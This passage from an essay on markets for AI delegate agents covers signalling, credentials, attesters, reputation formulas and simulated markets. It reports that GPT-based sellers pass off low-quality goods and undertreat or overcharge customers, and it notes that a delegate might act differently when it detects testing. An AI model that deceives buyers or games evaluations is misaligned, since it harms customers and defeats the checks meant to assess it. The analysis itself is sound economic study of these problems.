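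A freelancer with good reviews will probably be about as skilled next month, but a router can't assume the same of a delegate. The delegate's reviews describe the model, instructions and tools that were behind the listing at the time, and the vendor can change all three overnight. He et al. therefore measure each combination of model, host and task separately, and expect the results to go out of date.

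## Verification and reputation

Measurements of a delegate go out of date, so routers have to keep repeating them, and the cost of each one matters. Akerlof's fifth premise, that sellers have no cheap way to prove quality, is true of some delegates and false of others. A program can check for a cent or two whether a tool returned the right product price, but somebody has to read a contract to check whether a summary of it is correct.

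### Signals, menus and disclosure

Signalling is one of several ways economists have proposed around Akerlof's problem. A good seller does something that a bad seller would find too difficult or expensive to copy. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability if able people find it easier to get than less able people do, even if the course taught nothing useful.

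In screening, the less informed side makes offers that lead the other side to reveal what it knows. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) studied insurers that sell full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. People who expect to claim choose full cover, while people at low risk accept partial cover to save money.

A router could get vendors to reveal the quality of their delegates by offering a choice of payment terms. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a good delegate is right 92% of the time, and a bad one is right 55% of the time. The router offers every vendor either 50 cents for any answer or 80 cents for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The good delegate's vendor takes the second offer because it expects to earn about 74 cents per answer. The bad delegate's vendor would expect only 44 cents from that offer, so it takes the flat 50. This works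 only if the router can check answers and vendors know how good their delegates are. An overconfident vendor might choose the second offer for a bad delegate.

Sellers can also publish evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if evidence costs nothing and buyers can check it, almost every seller will disclose it. Suppose three delegates are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and routers pay 70 cents, the value of an average answer. The vendor of the 90% delegate publishes its test results and gets 90 cents. Routers then value the other two delegates at 60 cents, so the vendor of the 70% delegate publishes too. Only the vendor of the 50% delegate publishes nothing, and routers can infer from this that its delegate is the worst. This is Akerlof's unravelling in reverse, because the best sellers disclose their quality first instead of leaving the market first.

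The process stops early if evidence costs money. If publishing costs 15 cents per task, the 90% delegate still gains from it, but the 70% delegate would end up with 55 cents instead of 60, so its vendor publishes nothing. The process also depends on routers treating a missing figure as a sign of low accuracy. An A2A card has no field for accuracy, so a router today can't infer anything from a missing figure, and a vendor may have no figure to publish because it never ran a test.

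Disclosure is often incomplete in other markets too. According to earlier research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI*, makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily while makers of less healthy ones often don't, and compulsory labels shift demand. Compulsory disclosure can cause new problems, though. Public report cards for health care made some providers choosier about which patients they treated.

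### A credential that bad delegates can't afford

Mittal's second theorem gives the exact condition under which proof of quality works. Suppose vendors can obtain a credential, such as a signed test result. It costs the vendor of a good delegate an amount *h*, and it costs the vendor of a bad delegate *h* plus an extra amount *c*. Let *g* be what a vendor gains when routers believe that its delegate is good instead of bad. There is an equilibrium in which only good delegates hold the credential exactly when:

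*h* ≤ *g* and *h* + *c* > *g*

The first condition ensures that the vendor of a good delegate doesn't lose by proving its quality, and the second ensures that the vendor of a bad delegate would lose by faking it. Mittal shows that nothing else in the model, including free claims, can separate the two types. Bad delegates can't be the only ones holding a credential, because good delegates could get the same one for less.

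With Mittal's reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.55, and a correct answer worth $1, the better agent is worth 37 cents more per task, or $370 more over 1,000 tasks. A credential that costs a good vendor $100 and a bad one $500 separates them, because only the good vendor would profit from buying it. If the bad vendor could fake the credential for $300, it would, and routers could no longer rely on it.

Credentials can leave even good vendors worse off. If half the delegates are good and none has a credential, routers pay 73.5 cents per task. With credentials, a good vendor gets 92 cents minus the cost of the credential. If that cost is more than 18.5 cents per task, the vendor would earn more in a market without credentials, but it still has to buy a credential because routers assume that any delegate without one is bad.

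This also limits Mittal's claim that separation is the only reasonable outcome whenever faking costs enough. The argument is that a market without credentials couldn't last, because the first good vendor to get one would profit. With these numbers, that vendor profits only if the credential costs less than 18.5 cents. Between 18.5 and 37 cents, a market with credentials and a market without them can both last.

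Credentials can also restore the incentive to invest in quality. A vendor will pay up to *g* − *h* to make its delegate good. If a credential costs 10 cents per task, the vendor will pay up to 27 cents per task for quality, compared with nothing if there were no credentials. When Mittal raised the cost of faking in a simulation, reliability rose sharply from about 0.65 to 0.92 as the cost passed the gain. Like Mittal's other simulation, this illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

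### Ten tasks with known answers

A bad delegate usually can't fake a test result, but it can pass by luck. Suppose a router gives each candidate ten tasks with known answers and accepts those that get at least nine right. If the tasks are independent, a delegate of quality *q* passes with probability *q*¹⁰ + 10*q*⁹(1 − *q*).

| True quality | Chance of passing | Average attempts needed to pass |
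|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 0.55 | 2% | 43 |

If half the candidates are good, with a quality of 0.92, and the other half have a quality of 0.55, about 97% of those that pass are good. If only one candidate in ten is good, about 80% of those that pass are, so a pass is a less reliable sign of quality when good candidates are rarer. The test also rejects 19% of good candidates and is poor at distinguishing a quality of 0.92 from 0.80. A test of 100 tasks with a pass mark of 87 would pass about 97% of candidates at 0.92 and 5% at 0.80, but it costs ten times as much.

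Mittal's theorem is relevant to the test when vendors can retake it. Suppose a pass is worth $370 to a bad vendor, and each attempt costs a fee and uses new tasks. The vendor needs 43 attempts on average to pass, so any fee above about $8.60 per attempt deters it. A good vendor would pay up to about $300. But a vendor can copy its delegate, so one pass might bring in 100,000 tasks and be worth $37,000. The tester would then have to charge more than about $860 per attempt or limit retakes. Limiting retakes works only if the tester can recognise a vendor that returns under another name.

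### Costs, stale results and bought testers

The cost of a test depends mostly on who can check the answers. Tang and colleagues could measure all 20 of their data tools for less than $9, because each answer was a simple fact about a product or an account. If a lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs half an hour to check a contract summary, checking ten summaries costs $1,000. Spread over 1,000 summaries that a router has to assign, that is $1 each, more than the 37 cents the router would gain by choosing a good delegate over a bad one.

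Routers can avoid each testing the same delegate by relying on an attester, an independent party that tests the delegate once and signs the result. But an attester might take money from the vendors it tests. Mittal suggests that attesters publish full transcripts of reproducible tests, so that anyone can rerun them and expose a fabricated score. Attesters could also put up a bond and forfeit it if an audit finds inflated scores. As a last resort, a router can compare an attester's scores with its own results and stop trusting the attester if its scores are repeatedly too high.

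Mittal concedes that rerunning a test doesn't reveal whether the attester chose tasks that suit the delegate, such as short leases for a summariser that struggles with merger agreements. Publishing the tasks also lets a vendor tune its delegate to them. Keeping them secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check the attester's work.

Under Mittal's proposal, each listing would state which test the delegate took, when, on how many tasks, with which version of the model, and under what conditions its accuracy falls. The result would expire after a set time, such as 30 days, and a change of version would trigger a new test. But the vendor reports the version, so a vendor that secretly swaps models could leave the version number unchanged, and routers would keep using the old result until it expired. Any test is also much less useful if a delegate can tell when it is being tested and behaves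 differently the rest of the time.

### Labels that show where a score came from

LDP, the protocol developed by Prakash, attaches a label to each quality score so that a router can see who produced it.

| Label | Who produced the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | The delegate | Nobody has checked it |
| Runtime-observed | The LDP software, from the delegate's recent jobs | A new delegate has no score |
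| Issuer-attested | A third party that the router trusts | The third party may be careless or biased |
| Externally benchmarked | An outside service, using standard tasks | The tasks may not resemble the router's own |

Each label applies to one skill, so a delegate might have a benchmarked score for writing code but only a self-claimed one for creative writing. Prakash recommends that routers consider how recent a score is and whether it covers the right kind of task, and that they give a self-claimed 0.95 less weight than a benchmarked 0.85.

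Prakash's claim that a router accepting only the last two kinds of score is "immune to the provenance paradox" is too strong, because the attested scores in the simulation were perfectly accurate and real ones won't be. Prakash acknowledges that no working attestation system exists yet. LDP still needs rules for identifying attesters, signing their claims and setting expiry dates. Until it has them, nothing obvious stops a vendor from labeling an invented score "externally benchmarked".

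Runtime scores don't require an attester. The software can easily record delays and error messages, but somebody still has to check whether the work is correct.

### Do people use quality labels?

*When Life Gives You AI* tested how 330 people responded to labels of this kind. Each person decided whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

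Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. One group of 30 people, whose pool had nine bad systems, also saw a data-quality label that fully revealed which system was good.

Without labels, people picked bad systems about as often as they would by chance. With accuracy labels, they picked fewer bad systems, however many systems were bad. Their earnings rose by the equivalent of about 1.2 extra correct decisions in ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was about 0.3 and not statistically significant. The labels were of little help in that case because three of the four systems whose labels showed high accuracy were bad. Even someone who read the labels perfectly would have picked a bad system 75% of the time when they delegated.

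The accuracy labels didn't change how often people delegated. People who could see which system was right 90% of the time delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins less than they would have by always delegating, a loss equal to about five correct decisions out of 30. The researchers suggest that people were overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

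Attested quality can therefore reduce displacement without ending it, at least when the router is a person. More than 40% of the decisions went to people instead of the best system, though the people were probably much less accurate. That group had only 30 people, however, and an AI router might behave very differently. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad, since a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

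### Reputation as a deterrent

A router that can't afford to test delegates in advance can still learn from their past work, and the fear of losing a good reputation may keep vendors honest. Mittal gives a rough formula for the expected cost of cheating:

deterrent ≈ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *p* × *g*

Here *g* is the extra income per period that a vendor gets from a good reputation, and *p* is the chance per period that routers catch it cheating. The discount factor *d* is what a dollar in the next period is worth to the vendor today, so a patient vendor that expects to stay in business has a *d* close to 1. The fraction *d*/(1 − *d*) is the present value of receiving a dollar in every future period, which is $9 when *d* is 0.9.

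If cheating brings a one-time gain of *g*, the vendor loses by cheating when the deterrent is greater than *g*. The *g* cancels, which leaves *p* > (1 − *d*)/*d*. The chance of detection, *p*, has to exceed about 11% when *d* is 0.9, but only about 1% for a very patient vendor with a *d* of 0.99. When *d* is 0.5, even certain detection would only cancel out the gain.

To have an 11% chance per job of catching an error by a delegate that is right 55% of the time, a router has to check about a quarter of the jobs. The delegate gets 45% of its jobs wrong, so checking one job in ten would find an error on only 4.5% of them. Checking a quarter would also catch a delegate of quality 0.92 in an honest mistake about once every 50 jobs, so a router that dropped delegates after a single error would soon lose its good ones.

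The formula best fits a vendor that has a good delegate but is tempted to switch to a cheaper model. If routers catch it, that vendor loses a premium it could have kept by staying honest. A vendor whose delegate has always been bad could never have earned the premium honestly, so losing it leaves the vendor no worse off than if it had told the truth from the start. The threat of a damaged reputation therefore works better against moral hazard than against adverse selection, although a record of past work still helps routers avoid bad delegates.

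Routers could deter the bad vendor by never hiring it again after they catch it lying. Under such a ban, with *d* at 0.9 and ignoring running costs, Mittal's bad delegate would be better off telling the truth if the chance of detection is above about 7.5%.

### Starting again under a new name

A ban does little if the vendor can come back under a new name, as the deceptive operator in *Agent Bazaar* did whenever its ratings fell too low. Mittal's formula assumes that a vendor never recovers a lost reputation. A vendor that can start again loses the premium only until routers trust its new name. The table shows how this changes the required chance of detection when *d* is 0.9 and new names are free.

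| Periods before routers trust a new name | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 3 | 41% |
| 10 | 17% |
| Never | 11% |

Routers can defend themselves by making newcomers wait longer, but honest newcomers then wait as long as cheats. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment at first, and that no other arrangement does much better when people can freely change names. An entry fee would allow routers to trust newcomers sooner, but it would keep out some honest ones that expect to earn little.

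Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) argue in *Tempting the Agent* that a good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. In their model, customers entrust more money to an agent with a better score and a longer record. The agent can work honestly for a fee, or take some of the money and continue with a damaged reputation. A better reputation increases both the fees it would lose by cheating and the amount it could take.

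If reputations change slowly and the agent has put up no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when the share of the money that the agent can take now is greater than the present value of all its fees. In the baseline simulation, the agent can take 70% and the fee is 6%. With a discount factor of 0.90, the fees are worth 60% of the money handled in one period, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At 0.95, they are worth 120%, so a better reputation makes the agent more honest.

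Gatta and colleagues also find that having to start again from nothing deters an established agent more than keeping its old identity with a lower score. The old identity's long record continues to attract customers. A vendor that can choose between the two will take whichever leaves it better off, so free new names can only reduce the punishment.

Requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat helps deter cheating, but it ties up their money. In simulations, larger deposits generally made cheating profitable in fewer situations. However, honest agents in the model put less effort into quality when the deposit is larger, because each extra job earns them less. They also put in less effort as their score rises, because they have less left to gain.

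This model is purely theoretical, and its results depend on how much an agent can gain by cheating. A contract summariser that cheats saves only the cost of running a better model, which may be a few cents per task. An agent that handles customers' payments is closer to the case Gatta and colleagues describe.

### Ratings and warranties among AI sellers

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* compares ratings with warranties in a simulated market where GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller that sells a low-quality product as high-quality makes a profit of $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4.

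In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also offer a warranty by setting aside $8. A buyer who suspected fraud could pay $1 to challenge the seller, and received the $8 if the seller's claim was false. An honest seller gets the $8 back, while a dishonest seller that is successfully challenged loses $2 on the sale. Cheating on a warranted product stops paying once buyers challenge more than one in four false claims. The table shows averages over five runs.

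| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warranties did much better than ratings alone, but the comparison is biased against ratings. Prices were fixed and buyers had enough money that every product sold, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's revenue. A seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale, but sellers in the ratings-only market cheated on only about 13% of them.

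Incentives can't fully explain the effect of warranties either. Warranties were optional, and products without them also sold, so a dishonest seller could have avoided the penalty by not offering one. The sellers may have become more honest simply because they read about the penalty in their instructions.

The results also changed greatly when sellers could message each other. The researchers used this channel to pressure sellers financially, with messages about higher platform fees, a price war or debts. With ratings alone, fraudulent sales ranged from 7 to 10, far below the 46 in the first experiment. Either the channel or the messages seem to have reduced cheating more than the warranties had. Adding warranties cut fraudulent sales to zero under higher fees and to one under debt, but made no clear difference in the price war (8 against 10).

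### When the customer can't judge the work

Ratings and warranties depend on buyers finding out what they received. With services such as car repair and medicine, customers may never know whether they needed what they paid for. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* simulates such a market with GPT-5.1 as four sellers and four customers. Each customer has either a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers know which. A cheap treatment fixes small problems and an expensive one fixes both. Sellers can therefore provide too little treatment or too much, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

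Customers learned whether their problem was solved, so they could notice when a seller had done too little, but they were much less able to tell when a seller had done or charged too much. In some markets, customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so each seller could build a reputation with each customer. In some markets, customers could see which treatment they had received, and sellers had to charge the price for that treatment. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved over 16 rounds, next to results from an earlier experiment with people.

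| | People | AI sellers with no stated goal | AI sellers told to maximise their own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 47% | 50% |
| Reputation | 14% | 78% | 19% |
| Visible treatment | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Both | 46% | 50% | 35% |

For people, visible treatment helped a lot and reputation helped a little. For AI agents, the effects were large but inconsistent. Reputation raised the gain when sellers had no stated goal but cut it by more than half when the researchers told sellers to maximise their own earnings. In the second case, customers did worse than if they had stayed out of the market. They kept returning to sellers that had cheated them as long as prices were low, so sellers had little reason to protect their reputations.

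The fixed number of rounds may also have weakened the effect of reputation. In the last round, a seller has no future business to protect, so customers should expect it to cheat whatever its reputation. The seller then has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Mittal's formula avoids this problem by assuming that the market has no known end.

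The sellers' instructions mattered much more than the market's rules. Sellers with no stated goal, or with instructions to maximise their own earnings, undertreated 87% to 100% of customers with big problems. When the researchers told sellers to care only about fairness or about everyone's total earnings, that share never exceeded 13%, and the markets achieved 75% to 95% of the possible gain. But most vendors have little reason to give their agents such instructions. In markets where treatment was not visible, sellers that aimed to maximise total earnings charged so little that they lost money.

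Liability, which required sellers to solve the customer's problem, was the only rule that worked whatever the sellers' goals. In the single-round markets where the researchers tested it, every customer took part, although selfish sellers still overcharged them. Without it, most customers stayed away. The simulation enforced liability by preventing sellers from choosing an inadequate treatment. Outside a simulation, a law firm would first have to notice that a summary had confused the two parties, and then show that the delegate was at fault.
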